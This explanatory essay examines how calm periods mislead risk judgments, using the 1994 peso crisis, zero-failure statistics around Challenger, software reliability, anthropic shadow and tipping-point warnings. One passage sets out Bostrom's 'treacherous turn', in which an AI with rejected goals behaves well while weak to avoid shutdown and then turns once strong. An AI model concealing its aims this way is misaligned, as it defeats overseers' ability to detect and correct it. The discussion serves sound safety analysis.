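# Quiet periods before technological crises and how they mislead risk assessment

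## The claim that calm misleads, and how it can be tested

A quiet period is a time when a suspected hazard causes no harm that people notice. Engineers, regulators, investors and users often read such a period as a sign of safety, and they are often right. Most bridges that have stood for fifty years, for example, will stand for another year. But some bad accidents and financial collapses came after years without visible trouble. Work in probability theory, psychology, economics and accident investigation bears on when calm is good evidence of safety, and people now ask the same question about artificial intelligence.

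A well-known wording of the idea comes from Rudiger Dornbusch, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In Frontline's *dr. rudi dornbusch*, an interview for an American television documentary, he explained why Wall Street had not foreseen Mexico's 1994 currency crisis. He said that a crisis takes longer to arrive than people expect and then unfolds "much faster than you would have thought". Of Mexico he added, "It took forever and then it took a night." TCM's catalogue entry, *Murder, Money, and Mexico*, dates the programme to 8 April 1997, so this is apparently the earliest source for the remark. Dornbusch (2002), in *A Primer on Emerging-Market Crises*, used nearly the same words about crises that spread from one weak economy to another.

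Dornbusch's remark is narrower than the way people use it. He had already diagnosed a weakness, an overvalued currency, and was talking about the timing of a crisis. In the same answer, he said that overvaluation is not the same thing as a crisis, and that it is not enough to say a crisis will happen without knowing when. The broader idea that calm misleads also covers cases in which nobody knows whether there is a weakness.

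### Mexico in 1994

Mexico kept the peso almost fixed against the dollar to bring inflation down, but Mexican prices kept rising faster than American ones. *Currency Crises and Collapses* (Dornbusch, Goldfajn and Valdés, 1995) put the rise in Mexican wholesale prices, measured in dollars, at 55.5% between 1988 and 1993, compared with 11.1% for American wholesale prices. Mexican goods became expensive and imports grew. By 1994 the country needed foreign money worth about 7% of its annual output to cover the gap. *Mexican Soap Opera* (Belejack, 1995) described Dornbusch as having preached for three years that the peso was too high.

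Foreign money kept flowing into Mexico for most of 1994. *Tequila Hangover*, a chapter in the official history of the International Monetary Fund (the lender to countries that run short of foreign currency), records little alarm inside the Fund. In February its board took a mostly favourable view of Mexico. In March an assassin killed the leading presidential candidate and the central bank began to lose dollars fast, but the United States set up a $6 billion credit line and the outflow soon slowed. American officials and Fund staff concluded that the shortage of cash had been temporary. As late as 30 November, the board discussed a new kind of loan for countries with sound policies, with Mexico as the model candidate. The calm was partly due to old data. Fund staff's newest figures on Mexico's dollar reserves were for mid-October, and they showed no significant worsening since April.

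On 19 December rebels took over several towns in the southern state of Chiapas, and Mexican stocks and bonds fell sharply. The government devalued the peso by 15% the next morning. It lost $6.4 billion of reserves in one week, and by 22 December it had given up defending the new rate and the peso had lost 28% of its value. Stanley Fischer, the Fund's second-in-command, learned of the devaluation only the night before, from an aside in a phone call about the Middle East. By the time Mexico asked the Fund for money, on 6 January 1995, the peso was down 40%.

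### Terms

Besides "quiet period" (the years in which a house with bad wiring does not burn), a few words need fixed meanings.

- Hazard rate: the chance of an accident per unit of time or use, given that none has happened yet. An example is the chance that a light bulb which still works tonight will fail tomorrow.
- Exposure: how much a system has been used in the conditions under which it could fail. For a roof, count the rainstorms and leave out the dry days.
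- Near miss: an event that could have ended in disaster and did not, largely by luck. A driver nods off and drifts across the centre line of an empty road.
- Latency: the delay between the cause of a harm and its becoming visible. Sunburn appears hours after the afternoon on the beach.
- False alarm: a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if everyone had ignored the warning. Burnt toast sets off the smoke detector.
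- Warning shot: a limited, visible harm that shows a larger one is possible. A pan fire scorches one cupboard.

Applying these terms to real events takes judgment. The run on the peso in March 1994 looks like a near miss to someone who thinks the credit line arrived just in time, but officials took it as proof that Mexico could cope.

### Four claims in one saying

"Calm misleads" can mean any of four things, and each can be true while the other three are false:

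- Quiet is weak evidence of low risk.
- Quiet makes people less watchful.
- Quiet can itself raise the risk.
- Harm can outrun the response.

How strongly a quiet period indicates safety depends on how long dangerous systems usually stay quiet. Goldfajn and Valdés (1996), in *The Aftermath of Appreciations*, measured this for currencies, using monthly exchange rates for 93 countries from 1960 to 1994. Where a currency rose at least 25% above its long-run trend, the build-up from the first slight excess to the peak took 26.8 months on average. Two calm years were therefore weak evidence that the Mexican peso was sound, because a currency heading for a fall would usually have had about two calm years as well. If overvalued currencies had usually broken within six months, two calm years would have been good evidence. The claim that calm misleads is supported where dangerous and safe systems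 have similar stretches of quiet, and fails where a dangerous system with this much exposure would almost certainly have done harm by now.

Watchfulness can be observed directly in people's behaviour. Dornbusch and colleagues argued that the belief that trouble is years away "removes the urgency" for investors and policymakers alike. This is an interpretation rather than a measurement, though some facts fit it. Fund staff made their last full-scale visit to Mexico in December 1993, and in October 1994 they agreed to postpone the next one, a decision the head of the Fund later regarded as a major mistake. The stated reason, however, was to let a new government settle in, not complacency. Dornbusch also told Frontline that in 1993 he had shown President Carlos Salinas how closely Mexico was following Chile's path to its 1982 crash, and that Salinas understood and meant to devalue after the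 summer. If his recollection is accurate, Salinas was aware of the danger and still waited. Better evidence would come from comparing similar people who have the same information about the odds, some of whom have just lived through an accident and some of whom have not. If the calm group reduces its precautions by more than the calm justifies, the claim holds. A decline alone would not be enough, since people who relax because something has proved safer than they feared are making no mistake.

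A stronger claim is that quiet can raise the risk, and Mexico's debt in 1994 is typical of the evidence for it. After the assassination in March, investors avoided ordinary peso bills, so the government replaced them with *tesobonos*, which were paid in pesos but linked in value to the dollar. According to the IMF history, their share of the outstanding debt rose from 6% at the end of February to 50% at the end of November. This made borrowing much cheaper and kept the exchange rate steady, but it also meant that any devaluation would increase the government's debts. Dornbusch later argued more generally that the longer a government postpones a crisis, the worse its balance sheet becomes and the larger the fallout.

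The example does not quite fit the claim, though. The government issued *tesobonos* because investors were nervous, so the effort to preserve the quiet did more damage than any confidence the quiet inspired. The bonds also raised the cost of a devaluation, which is different from raising its probability. The claim would be fully supported if hazard rates (or the size of the eventual harm) grew with the length of the calm because of how people responded to it. Economists have found that banking crises tend to follow long spells of unusually low market volatility. But a third factor such as cheap foreign credit can produce both the calm and the debt, and a good test has to rule that out. Hazard rates that fall over time, as users find and repair faults, would count against the claim.

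To judge whether harm outran the response, we can compare the time from the first unmistakable sign until most of the damage is done with the time the fastest available response takes. Mexico looks like a clear case if we count from 19 December, but much less clear if we count from August, when a well-received election gave the government a calm moment to devalue and several senior officials opposed doing so. On the weekend of 19–20 November, the incoming president already thought devaluation inevitable, but the outgoing finance minister still blocked it. The authorities thus had months to act and did not. Mexico's collapse was also faster than is typical. In the cases that Goldfajn and Valdés collected, the return from peak overvaluation to normal took 11.1 months on average, less than half as long as the build-up. When they allowed for changes in the underlying economies, the build-up took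 12.3 months and the return 4.6. These data show the asymmetry that Dornbusch described, and Mexico is an extreme instance of it.

### The calms that nobody remembers

The evidence for all four claims comes largely from disasters, which is its main weakness. Dornbusch and colleagues compared four currency collapses (Chile in 1982, Mexico in 1982 and 1994, Finland in 1992) and found the same features in each: an overvalued currency, large external deficits, lenders who kept lending until just before the collapse, and a deep recession afterwards. The list is persuasive, but the researchers chose only cases that ended in collapse, so it cannot show how often such features lead to one.

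Invented numbers make the difficulty easier to see. Take 1,000 quiet periods, sorted by whether somebody gave a warning and whether harm followed.

| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 (the warnings people quote afterwards) | 162 (mostly forgotten) |
| No warning | 2 (the shocks "out of the blue") | 818 (nobody thinks of them as cases) |

Someone who reads only histories of disasters sees only the left-hand column, where 18 of 20 disasters had a warning beforehand, so people seem to ignore good warnings 90% of the time. Across the top row, 18 of 180 warnings came true, or 10%. Both figures are correct. The warnings are still useful in this example, since harm followed 10% of them and only about 1 in 400 of the periods without one. Calm came before all 20 disasters, but also before the 980 cases in which nothing happened, so knowing that a period was quiet does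 not help predict whether a disaster will follow.

Goldfajn and Valdés, two of the three economists who had compared the four collapses, pointed out that a sample of crises cannot give the probability that a currency 25% too high will end in one. They therefore collected every large overvaluation they could find, however it ended. They found 71 of at least 25%, measured against trend. Only 10% of these were corrected mainly through prices, with devaluation accounting for less than half of the correction. These exceptions included Nepal in 1972, Ethiopia in 1984 and Burundi in 1985, none of them a well-known example of a calm that lasted. Including cases that did not end in crisis therefore supported the pessimists in this field, at least about devaluation. But a devaluation need not be a disaster. Dornbusch recalled that it came as something of a relief for Britain and Italy in 1992.

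Filling in all four cells gives more mixed results. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed an early-warning system in which an economic indicator gives a "signal" when it crosses a threshold, and the signal counts as good if a crisis follows within 24 months. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) rebuilt the system for 20 countries between 1970 and 1995 and found 70 crises, defined as extreme combinations of a falling currency and shrinking reserves. Judged by the ratio of false signals to good ones, the best indicator was overvaluation. A crisis followed within 24 months in 59% of the months in which it signalled. For the worst indicator, the gap between banks' lending and deposit rates, the figure was 8%.

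The 59% should be compared with the chance that a month picked at random preceded a crisis. Seventy crises with 24 months before each would cover at most 1,680 of the roughly 6,240 country-months in the sample, or 27%, so that chance was perhaps one in four. The signal about doubled it. The signal also had two advantages that a real forecaster lacks. Its thresholds were the ones that worked best on the same data, and countries usually enter such studies because they have had at least one crisis. Edison expected the second bias to be small in a large and varied sample, but it matters when the figure is applied to other countries. In calmer countries, where only a tenth of months preceded a crisis, an equally good signal would be right about 30% of the time.

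The cell for warnings without harm also mixes three kinds of warning. Some were false alarms in the strict sense. Others led people to act, and the action prevented the harm. Still others were merely early. For example, a warning about the peso in the spring of 1992 would have counted as a bad signal under the 24-month rule, because the collapse came about 30 months later. Any count of false alarms about earlier technologies has the same problem.

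Even when the table includes every case, people can put some in the wrong row. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it seemed before it happened. People remember a vague worry as a clear warning if a disaster followed, and forget it if none did. Judgments that something was sound have the same weakness. Dornbusch argued that well-managed emerging economies with good balance sheets had suffered slowdowns in the previous twenty years but no crises, and he conceded that the proposition "risks circularity". The risk is that people call a balance sheet good because the country avoided a crisis.

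The remedy is to rely on what people wrote beforehand. Dornbusch passes this test on the peso. The IMF history cites his paper from the spring of 1994, which put the overvaluation at about 20% and predicted great damage without a devaluation. In July, *The Economist* reported that a growing number of pundits expected one. But hardly anyone had predicted on record the scale of what followed. De Long, in *Comment*, summarised a later study which found that the available information had looked bad throughout 1993 and 1994, yet most analysts still missed the size of the imbalance. The Bank of Mexico never accepted even that much, and its 1995 annual report put the weight on the year's political violence. Fischer's case is perhaps the most telling. In April 1994, while still Dornbusch's colleague at MIT, he agreed that the peso was too high. On 20 December he was ready to endorse the devaluation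 in public, because he thought Mexico's policies were basically sound apart from the exchange rate.

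## Probability theory on what a run without accidents proves

Goldfajn and Valdés had to collect decades of exchange rates to judge what a calm period implies about a currency. One line of algebra gives a first answer to the same question about a machine that either works or fails on each use.

### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose that every launch of a rocket has the same chance p of ending in disaster, and that one launch does not affect the next. The chance of n safe launches in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long safe run would take remarkable luck, so a long safe run counts against large values of p. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They look for the value of p at which a run this good would come up only one time in twenty:

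(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this standard, a surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a certain complication can rule out a rate above 1% for that complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula, for n above 30, to doctors who read of complication rates of zero.

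The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without the loss of a vehicle when Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986. For fewer than 30 flights, the exact formula is better than the rule of three: 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117. At 95% confidence, the Shuttle's record was compatible with a failure rate of up to 11.7% per flight, or more than one flight in nine. This is an upper limit, and the record gives little information about where below it the true rate lay.

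The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident, found that estimates within the programme of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of the risk, and management gave the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

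NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, and its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and a 99.98% chance if the managers were, so the record favoured the managers by a factor of only 1.27. The loss on the 25th flight then favoured the engineers by a factor of 1,000, the ratio of the two estimates. NASA would have needed 299 safe flights to rule out a risk of 1 in 100 at the 5% significance level, and about 300,000 to support the managers' figure from flights alone. The Shuttle flew 135 missions in all and lost two crews, or about one in 68.

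The engineers' argument relied on evidence other than the 24 flights. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that slightly better than 1 in 100 was possible with special care. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, which is a fair criticism of the comparison but does not justify an estimate of 1 in 100,000. Feynman based his estimate for the Shuttle's main engines on their own record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second. The engines were plainly improving, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission took about 500 seconds, that meant a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

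Near misses make such estimates possible without waiting for a disaster. Feynman argued that if the true risk had been 1 in 100,000, the flights would all have gone smoothly. But there had been problems, including damage to the booster seals that later failed on Challenger. He compared the official reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next".

A count of zero failures also depends on how people define failure. American aviation regulators treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. Shuttle officials found many cracked blades, and some argued that only a complete fracture should count. Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by that definition.

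The 3/n bound can also be far too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this pessimism compounds when someone combines several probabilities. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and each has passed 100 tests without a failure. The bound for each part is 3%, and using that figure for all ten gives a 26% chance that at least one part fails on the next use. But if every part really failed 3% of the time, the chance of all 1,000 tests passing would have been less than one in a trillion.

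*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more broadly that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions. A hospital that compares a new operation (no deaths in 30 cases, so an upper bound of about 10% on the death rate) with an old one known to kill 2% of patients would reject the new one simply because it is new. The alternative is to estimate the risk from everything already known about it, then use the clean record to adjust that estimate.

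### Ten quiet years, two hypotheses

Bayes' rule does this adjusting. It multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the chances they give to what happened.

Suppose a chemical plant is either well designed, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, or badly designed, with a 1 in 20 chance. Nobody knows which, so each possibility starts with a probability of 50%. Ten years then pass without a major accident. The chance of this was 99.0% if the plant is well designed and 59.9% if it is badly designed. The probability that it is badly designed has therefore fallen from 50% to 0.599 / (0.599 + 0.990), or 38%.

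A decade of calm lowers the probability of the bad hypothesis from 50% to 38%, and the chance of an accident next year from 2.6% to 1.9%. That justifies relaxing a little, but it would take 59 quiet years to push the bad hypothesis below 5%, and a single accident in year eleven would raise it to 97%.

The starting probability affects the final estimate more than ten years without an accident do. An inspector who began 90% sure that the plant was bad is still 84% sure after the ten years, while a manager who began at 1% is now at 0.6%. Both have reasoned correctly, and they still disagree almost as much as they did at the start.

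Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out the version in which the failure rate could be anything. A program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If its failure rate is λ per hour, the chance that it runs for another t hours is e^(−λt). Treat all values of λ as equally plausible beforehand, weight each by how well it accounts for the clean test, and average. The result is very simple:

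chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer knows nothing about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, the odds of another 1,000 such hours are even, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that assuming total ignorance is rather unrealistic, but a more realistic assumption would not close the gap between what such a run can show and what regulators require. For civil aircraft, regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, by the paper's figures, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the same observer would first have to watch a billion of them, which would take 114,000 years.

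Someone with good reasons to trust a program's designers may be right to expect it to run for a long time, but a much shorter test adds little to that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test began, so the test added only about four percentage points.

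Programmers tend to find and repair the software faults that cause frequent errors early on, so the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause errors. In some large systems, according to data that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A program can run smoothly for its owner's whole career and still be full of such faults. Each repair may also introduce a new fault that the earlier record doesn't cover. Because of this problem, under British nuclear guidelines, safety assessors could never assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record.

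### When the hazard has not started yet

All these calculations assume that the danger is already present. The plant in the example might instead be harmless below a pressure the operators have never exceeded, with an annual risk above it of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20, depending on the design. Ten quiet years at low pressure would then be certain under both hypotheses, so the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 50–50, even after a hundred quiet years. The same holds for a technology that becomes dangerous only above a level of capability it has not yet reached.

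The plant has run for a decade with no exposure at all, so counting its years, or even its uses, gives the wrong answer.

Bertrand Russell gave the best-known example of how a safe record can mislead in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day, the chicken comes to expect food when it sees him, and one day he wrings its neck. Russell was writing about induction in general, the step from "it has always happened" to "it will happen again". He concluded that repetition can make an expectation more probable but never certain. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, retold the story in *The Black Swan* (2007) with a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days before Thanksgiving. Taleb added that the turkey's confidence grows with each meal, so it is greatest just when the danger is greatest.

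One standard formula, which Littlewood and Strigini also use, puts the chance of another success after n successes in n trials at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a turkey that has been fed 1,000 times, the chance of another meal is therefore 99.9%. The arithmetic is sound, but the formula assumes that each day is an independent draw with the same odds, and the farmer plans the slaughter for a particular date. The turkey needed evidence from outside the quiet period, such as what happened to last year's turkeys or why people feed turkeys, because more meals would not have revealed the danger.

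The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a related idea to artificial intelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name "treacherous turn". Suppose that an AI system has goals its makers would reject and understands its own situation. While it is weak, open misbehaviour would get it corrected or shut down, so good behaviour serves its goals better. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it no longer has that reason to behave well. Observers would see the same good behaviour beforehand whether the system shared their aims or was waiting, so the ratio is 1, as in the low-pressure plant. Bostrom also imagined people being misled by years in which smarter systems cause fewer accidents, with everyone concluding that smarter systems are safer.

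Bostrom's case is harder than the turkey's because the system being tested produces the evidence, so longer testing of the same kind would not help. It also needs stronger assumptions, since the system must be good at concealment as soon as concealment becomes useful to it. If systems are clumsy at concealment first, some would be caught, and a clean record at that stage would be some evidence of safety. Published incidents with AI systems are relevant to whether such a stage exists. Tests that a system cannot recognise as tests, or inspection of its internal workings, could also distinguish a safe system from one hiding that it is dangerous, even when watching its behaviour cannot.

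A more general objection to threshold arguments is that anyone can invent a hazard that starts tomorrow, such as bread becoming poisonous, and no quiet period will count against it. The calculation gives no reason to worry about bread, because it leaves the odds where they were, and for bread they were negligible. A threshold argument removes one reason for comfort, but any reason for alarm has to come from other evidence, such as engineering knowledge of what high pressure does to the plant's welds. Much of the disagreement over whether quiet periods mislead is about how good that other evidence is.

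### Disasters that leave no survivors

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people who estimate such risks from the past will therefore set them too low. ("Anthropic" refers here to the effect of needing an observer at all.)

In the simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in some long period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving if it does. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive in 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited worlds, of which only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their geological record. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows with the deadliness of the event, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have "no confidence"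 in estimates from history. They thought the problem affected estimates for asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that these rely on traces left on Earth. Asteroid estimates based on telescope counts avoid the problem.

The figure of 5.5 is correct for those 1,000 worlds, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes what a survivor should conclude from it. Ćirković and colleagues start from a known risk and work out what records survivors will have, whereas a real survivor has to infer an unknown risk from the record.

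If another 1,000 worlds were calmer, with a 10% chance of an eruption, 900 would have no eruption and 100 would have one. People would survive in 10 of those 100.

| | Dangerous worlds (1,000) | Calm worlds (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, nobody survives | 450 | 90 |

A survivor who finds no eruption in the record lives in one of 1,400 worlds, of which 500 are dangerous, so the chance of being in a dangerous one is 36%. An observer on Mars, whom no volcano on Earth can hurt, would also see no eruption and calculate a 36% chance that Earth is dangerous. If there was an eruption, the survivor's chance of being in a dangerous world is 50 out of 60, or 83%. The Martian also counts eruptions that left no survivors and gets 500 out of 600, which is the same 83%. Survivors in dangerous worlds do have misleadingly clean records,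 but there are also fewer of them (550, against 910 in safe worlds), and the two effects cancel exactly. Thomas argues that believers in the shadow account for the first effect but forget the second.

Survivorship bias is still real. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is worthless as evidence about the diet, because a sample chosen this way would show the same result whether or not the diet worked. But if the researcher had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, it would be excellent evidence.

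*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a choice between two guns to reach much the same conclusion as Thomas. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at your head, pull the trigger and survive. People who keep their gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch survive both about one time in 1,000. You therefore have a strong reason to keep your gun, which you would not have if surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun you picked. Jonas Moss, a reader of the essay, at first argued that it was no evidence.

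The shadow does return in one setting the essay considers, where a vast number of inhabited planets share the same risk, so that all are dangerous or all are calm. Somebody survives either way. If you then reason as though you were a random pick from everyone alive at your stage of a planet's history, you learn nothing about the risk from your own existence, and in the example above a clean record lowers the chance of danger from 50% to only 48%, instead of 36%. But the answer depends on which observers you count as being at your stage, and nobody has a principled way to match stages between us and aliens. Thomas also objects, more basically, that ordinary reasoning about chances should not require a theory of how many observers exist.

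The size of the disagreement varies. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) estimated an upper limit on the rate of cosmic disasters that would destroy planets wholesale, using the ages of planets to avoid the anthropic shadow. Both their method and the 3/n rule give reassuring results. According to Thomas, their method gives at least 2.5 billion years between such disasters at 95% confidence, and he gets 4.5 billion by applying the 3/n rule to the 13.7 billion years that have passed without one.

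The anthropic shadow matters more in its popular form, the claim that surviving the Cold War proves nothing about the risk of nuclear war because we could not have been here otherwise. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* sets out to refute this claim, and the critics seem right that survival is some evidence about the risk. The evidence is weak because the record is short, not because observers are missing. At the 5% standard, eighty years without a nuclear war are compatible with a risk of up to 3.7% a year.

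### When quiet is strong evidence

Suppose the company in the chemical plant example has built 100 plants to the same design, and all have run for ten years without an accident, for a total of 1,000 plant-years. The chance of such a record would be far below one in a trillion if the design were bad, and 37% if it were good. This evidence is strong enough that the disagreement about starting odds no longer matters, and even the inspector who was 90% sure the design was bad should now accept that it is good.

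The world's commercial airlines make more than 30 million flights a year. If a particular kind of failure does not occur in a year, its rate is probably below 1 in 10 million flights, and this estimate does not depend on trusting the manufacturer. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about testing, but they accepted that records from very many copies in long use can demonstrate very high reliability. They denied only that anyone could know it in advance.

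An aircraft's safety record is better judged by its number of flights than by its years in service. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until July 2000 without a fatal accident, but only 14 aircraft were in airline service, so the fleet made relatively few flights. With so few flights, one crash was enough to turn an apparently perfect record into a poor one.

If copies of a system share a weakness, a thousand of them may amount to far fewer than a thousand separate tests. Littlewood and Strigini cite telephone switches in the American Bell system as an example of very reliable complex software. The switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service a year, but Littlewood and Strigini note that this was before the large outage of 15 January 1990.

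The hazard also has to stay the same for a past record to apply to the future. Designers usually change airliners in small steps, so most of an old model's record still applies to the new one. For software, Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two products are, and so no way to tell how much of one program's record applies to another. The same program may also behave differently for a different user.

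A delay between exposure and harm also weakens the evidence from a run without accidents. If a chemical has been on sale for twelve years and the illness it might cause takes ten years to appear, only customers from the first two years could have shown symptoms by now. Later customers add nothing to the evidence yet, even if sales have since grown tenfold.

*Homo sapiens* has gone about 200,000 years without going extinct. Thomas defends a calculation by which this record supports a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year about a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. Humans were exposed to volcanoes and asteroids under fairly steady conditions throughout that time, but almost all of those years provide no evidence about the risk from anything invented in the last century.

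## Models of sudden harm after a slow build-up

The calculations so far mostly estimate how much a quiet period reveals about a fixed hazard, but a hazard can also grow while nothing happens. This growth can go unnoticed in at least four ways: a quantity doubles steadily towards a harmful level, a system drifts towards a tipping point, calm encourages people to take more risk, or some safeguards decay while others still prevent accidents.

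### Steady doubling towards a threshold

Suppose a quantity doubles every four months, does no harm below a certain threshold, and starts at 1% of that threshold. It has to grow a hundredfold to reach the threshold, which takes 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), or about 27 months. Halfway through that time, it is still at only 10% of the threshold. It is at 12.5% a year before it reaches the threshold, and at 50% four months before.

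This matters most when a response takes time. If a safeguard takes a year to build, work has to start when the quantity is at an eighth of the harmful level, after more than a year without harm. If the quantity had risen in a straight line over the same 27 months, it would have been at 55% of the harmful level by then. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, which makes an early start less likely.

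An error in the doubling time can shift the forecast date more than a tenfold error in the starting level. If the quantity doubles every four months and began at 0.1% of the harmful level instead of 1%, it reaches the threshold only 13 months later. Starting from 1%, it reaches the threshold in 20 months if it doubles every three months, but in almost four years if it doubles every seven.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, illustrates the effect with Lake Michigan. Someone pours water into the empty lakebed and doubles the amount every 18 months. After 60 years the lakebed is still almost empty, after 80 years the water is 40 feet deep, and five years later the lake is full. (Working back from the 40 feet, the water at year 60 would be about a millimetre deep.) The commentary calls such analogies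 misleading for AI because exponential growth in a finite system cannot go on forever. However, Lake Michigan is also finite, and a limit prevents harm only if growth stops before the harmful level. Early data are a poor guide to whether it will. The table compares steady doubling with growth that starts at nearly the same pace but levels off at half the harmful level, following the S-shaped logistic curve that biologists use for populations.

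| Month | Steady doubling | Growth that levels off at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 12 | 8% | 7% |
| 16 | 16% | 12% |
| 20 | 32% | 20% |
| 24 | 64% | 28% |
| 27 | about 100% | 34% |

After a year, an observer would have to distinguish 8% from 7%, which is hopeless with noisy measurements. The observer therefore can't tell from the past growth rate whether the threshold is within reach without knowing what limits the growth.

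### Tipping points

In a second kind of system, conditions worsen gradually and the system copes, until a small further change tips it into a different state. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed evidence for such shifts in lakes, fisheries, the climate, the brain and financial markets. One of their examples is a model of a harvested population, such as a fish stock:

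dX/dt = X(1 − X/10) − cX²/(X² + 1)

X is the size of the stock. The first term is its natural growth and the second is the catch, which rises with the harvest pressure c. Solving the equation for the point at which growth and catch balance gives these results, in arbitrary units:

| Harvest pressure | Stock | Catch | Time to recover half of a small loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 8.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
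| 2.00 | 7.3 | 1.96 | 1.5 |
| 2.50 | 5.8 | 2.43 | 3.6 |
| 2.60 | 5.0 | 2.50 | 18 |
| 2.61 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 1.0 |

Anyone who judged this fishery by its catch would see an improvement with each increase in fishing pressure up to 2.60. At 2.61 the stock settles at less than a tenth of its previous size, and the catch falls by five-sixths. Returning to 2.60 doesn't bring the fish back, because the small stock is also stable at that pressure. The pressure has to drop below about 1.79 before the stock recovers.

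The last column is the basis of a proposed warning signal. As the tipping point approaches, the stock takes longer to recover from small losses, an effect called critical slowing down. Few managers can disturb a whole fishery to time its recovery, but weather and disease disturb it anyway, and slow recovery can be detected in ordinary data. Each measurement resembles the one before it more closely (higher autocorrelation) because the effects of the last disturbance haven't faded. The effects of successive disturbances also add up, so the fluctuations grow. If a share α of a disturbance remains at the next measurement, the variance of the fluctuations is σ²/(1 − α²), where σ is the size of a typical disturbance. In the fishery, with one measurement per unit of time, α rises from 0.46 at a pressure of 1 to 0.96 at a pressure of 2.6, and the variance rises about elevenfold.

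Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined, including the one that covered Antarctica in ice 34 million years ago. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) provides better evidence from an experiment in which ecologists added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. Unlike a real forecaster, however, the ecologists knew that they were pushing the lake towards a shift.

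Evidence from past climate shifts has the same weakness as histories of currency collapses, because researchers chose the cases because a shift had occurred. To test how much this matters, Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated many copies of a population under constant conditions, with no tipping point approaching. By chance, 266 of them collapsed. Before collapsing, many of these populations showed the rising variance or autocorrelation that is supposed to reveal a tipping point. This happens because a stable population can die out by chance only through a quick run of losses, which looks like slow recovery in the data. Counting these signals as successful forecasts would be wrong, because a population in that position was still more likely to recover than to collapse.

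In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings also measured how often the variance signal gives false alarms. They fitted one model of a stable system and one of a deteriorating system to each of three data sets (a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and an ancient glaciation), then generated 500 artificial histories from each model. When the signal was set to catch 90% of the approaching collapses, it gave false alarms in 49% of the stable histories for the simulated population, 81% for the water fleas and 93% for the glaciation. If one lake in ten were really deteriorating, an alarm would be correct only 17% of the time, even at the lowest of these false alarm rates. A method that compared the two models directly made no errors on the glaciation, which had 121 data points, but did no better than variance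 on the simulated population, which had 40. The tests also favored the signals, because the artificial collapses were of exactly the type that the signals are meant to detect.

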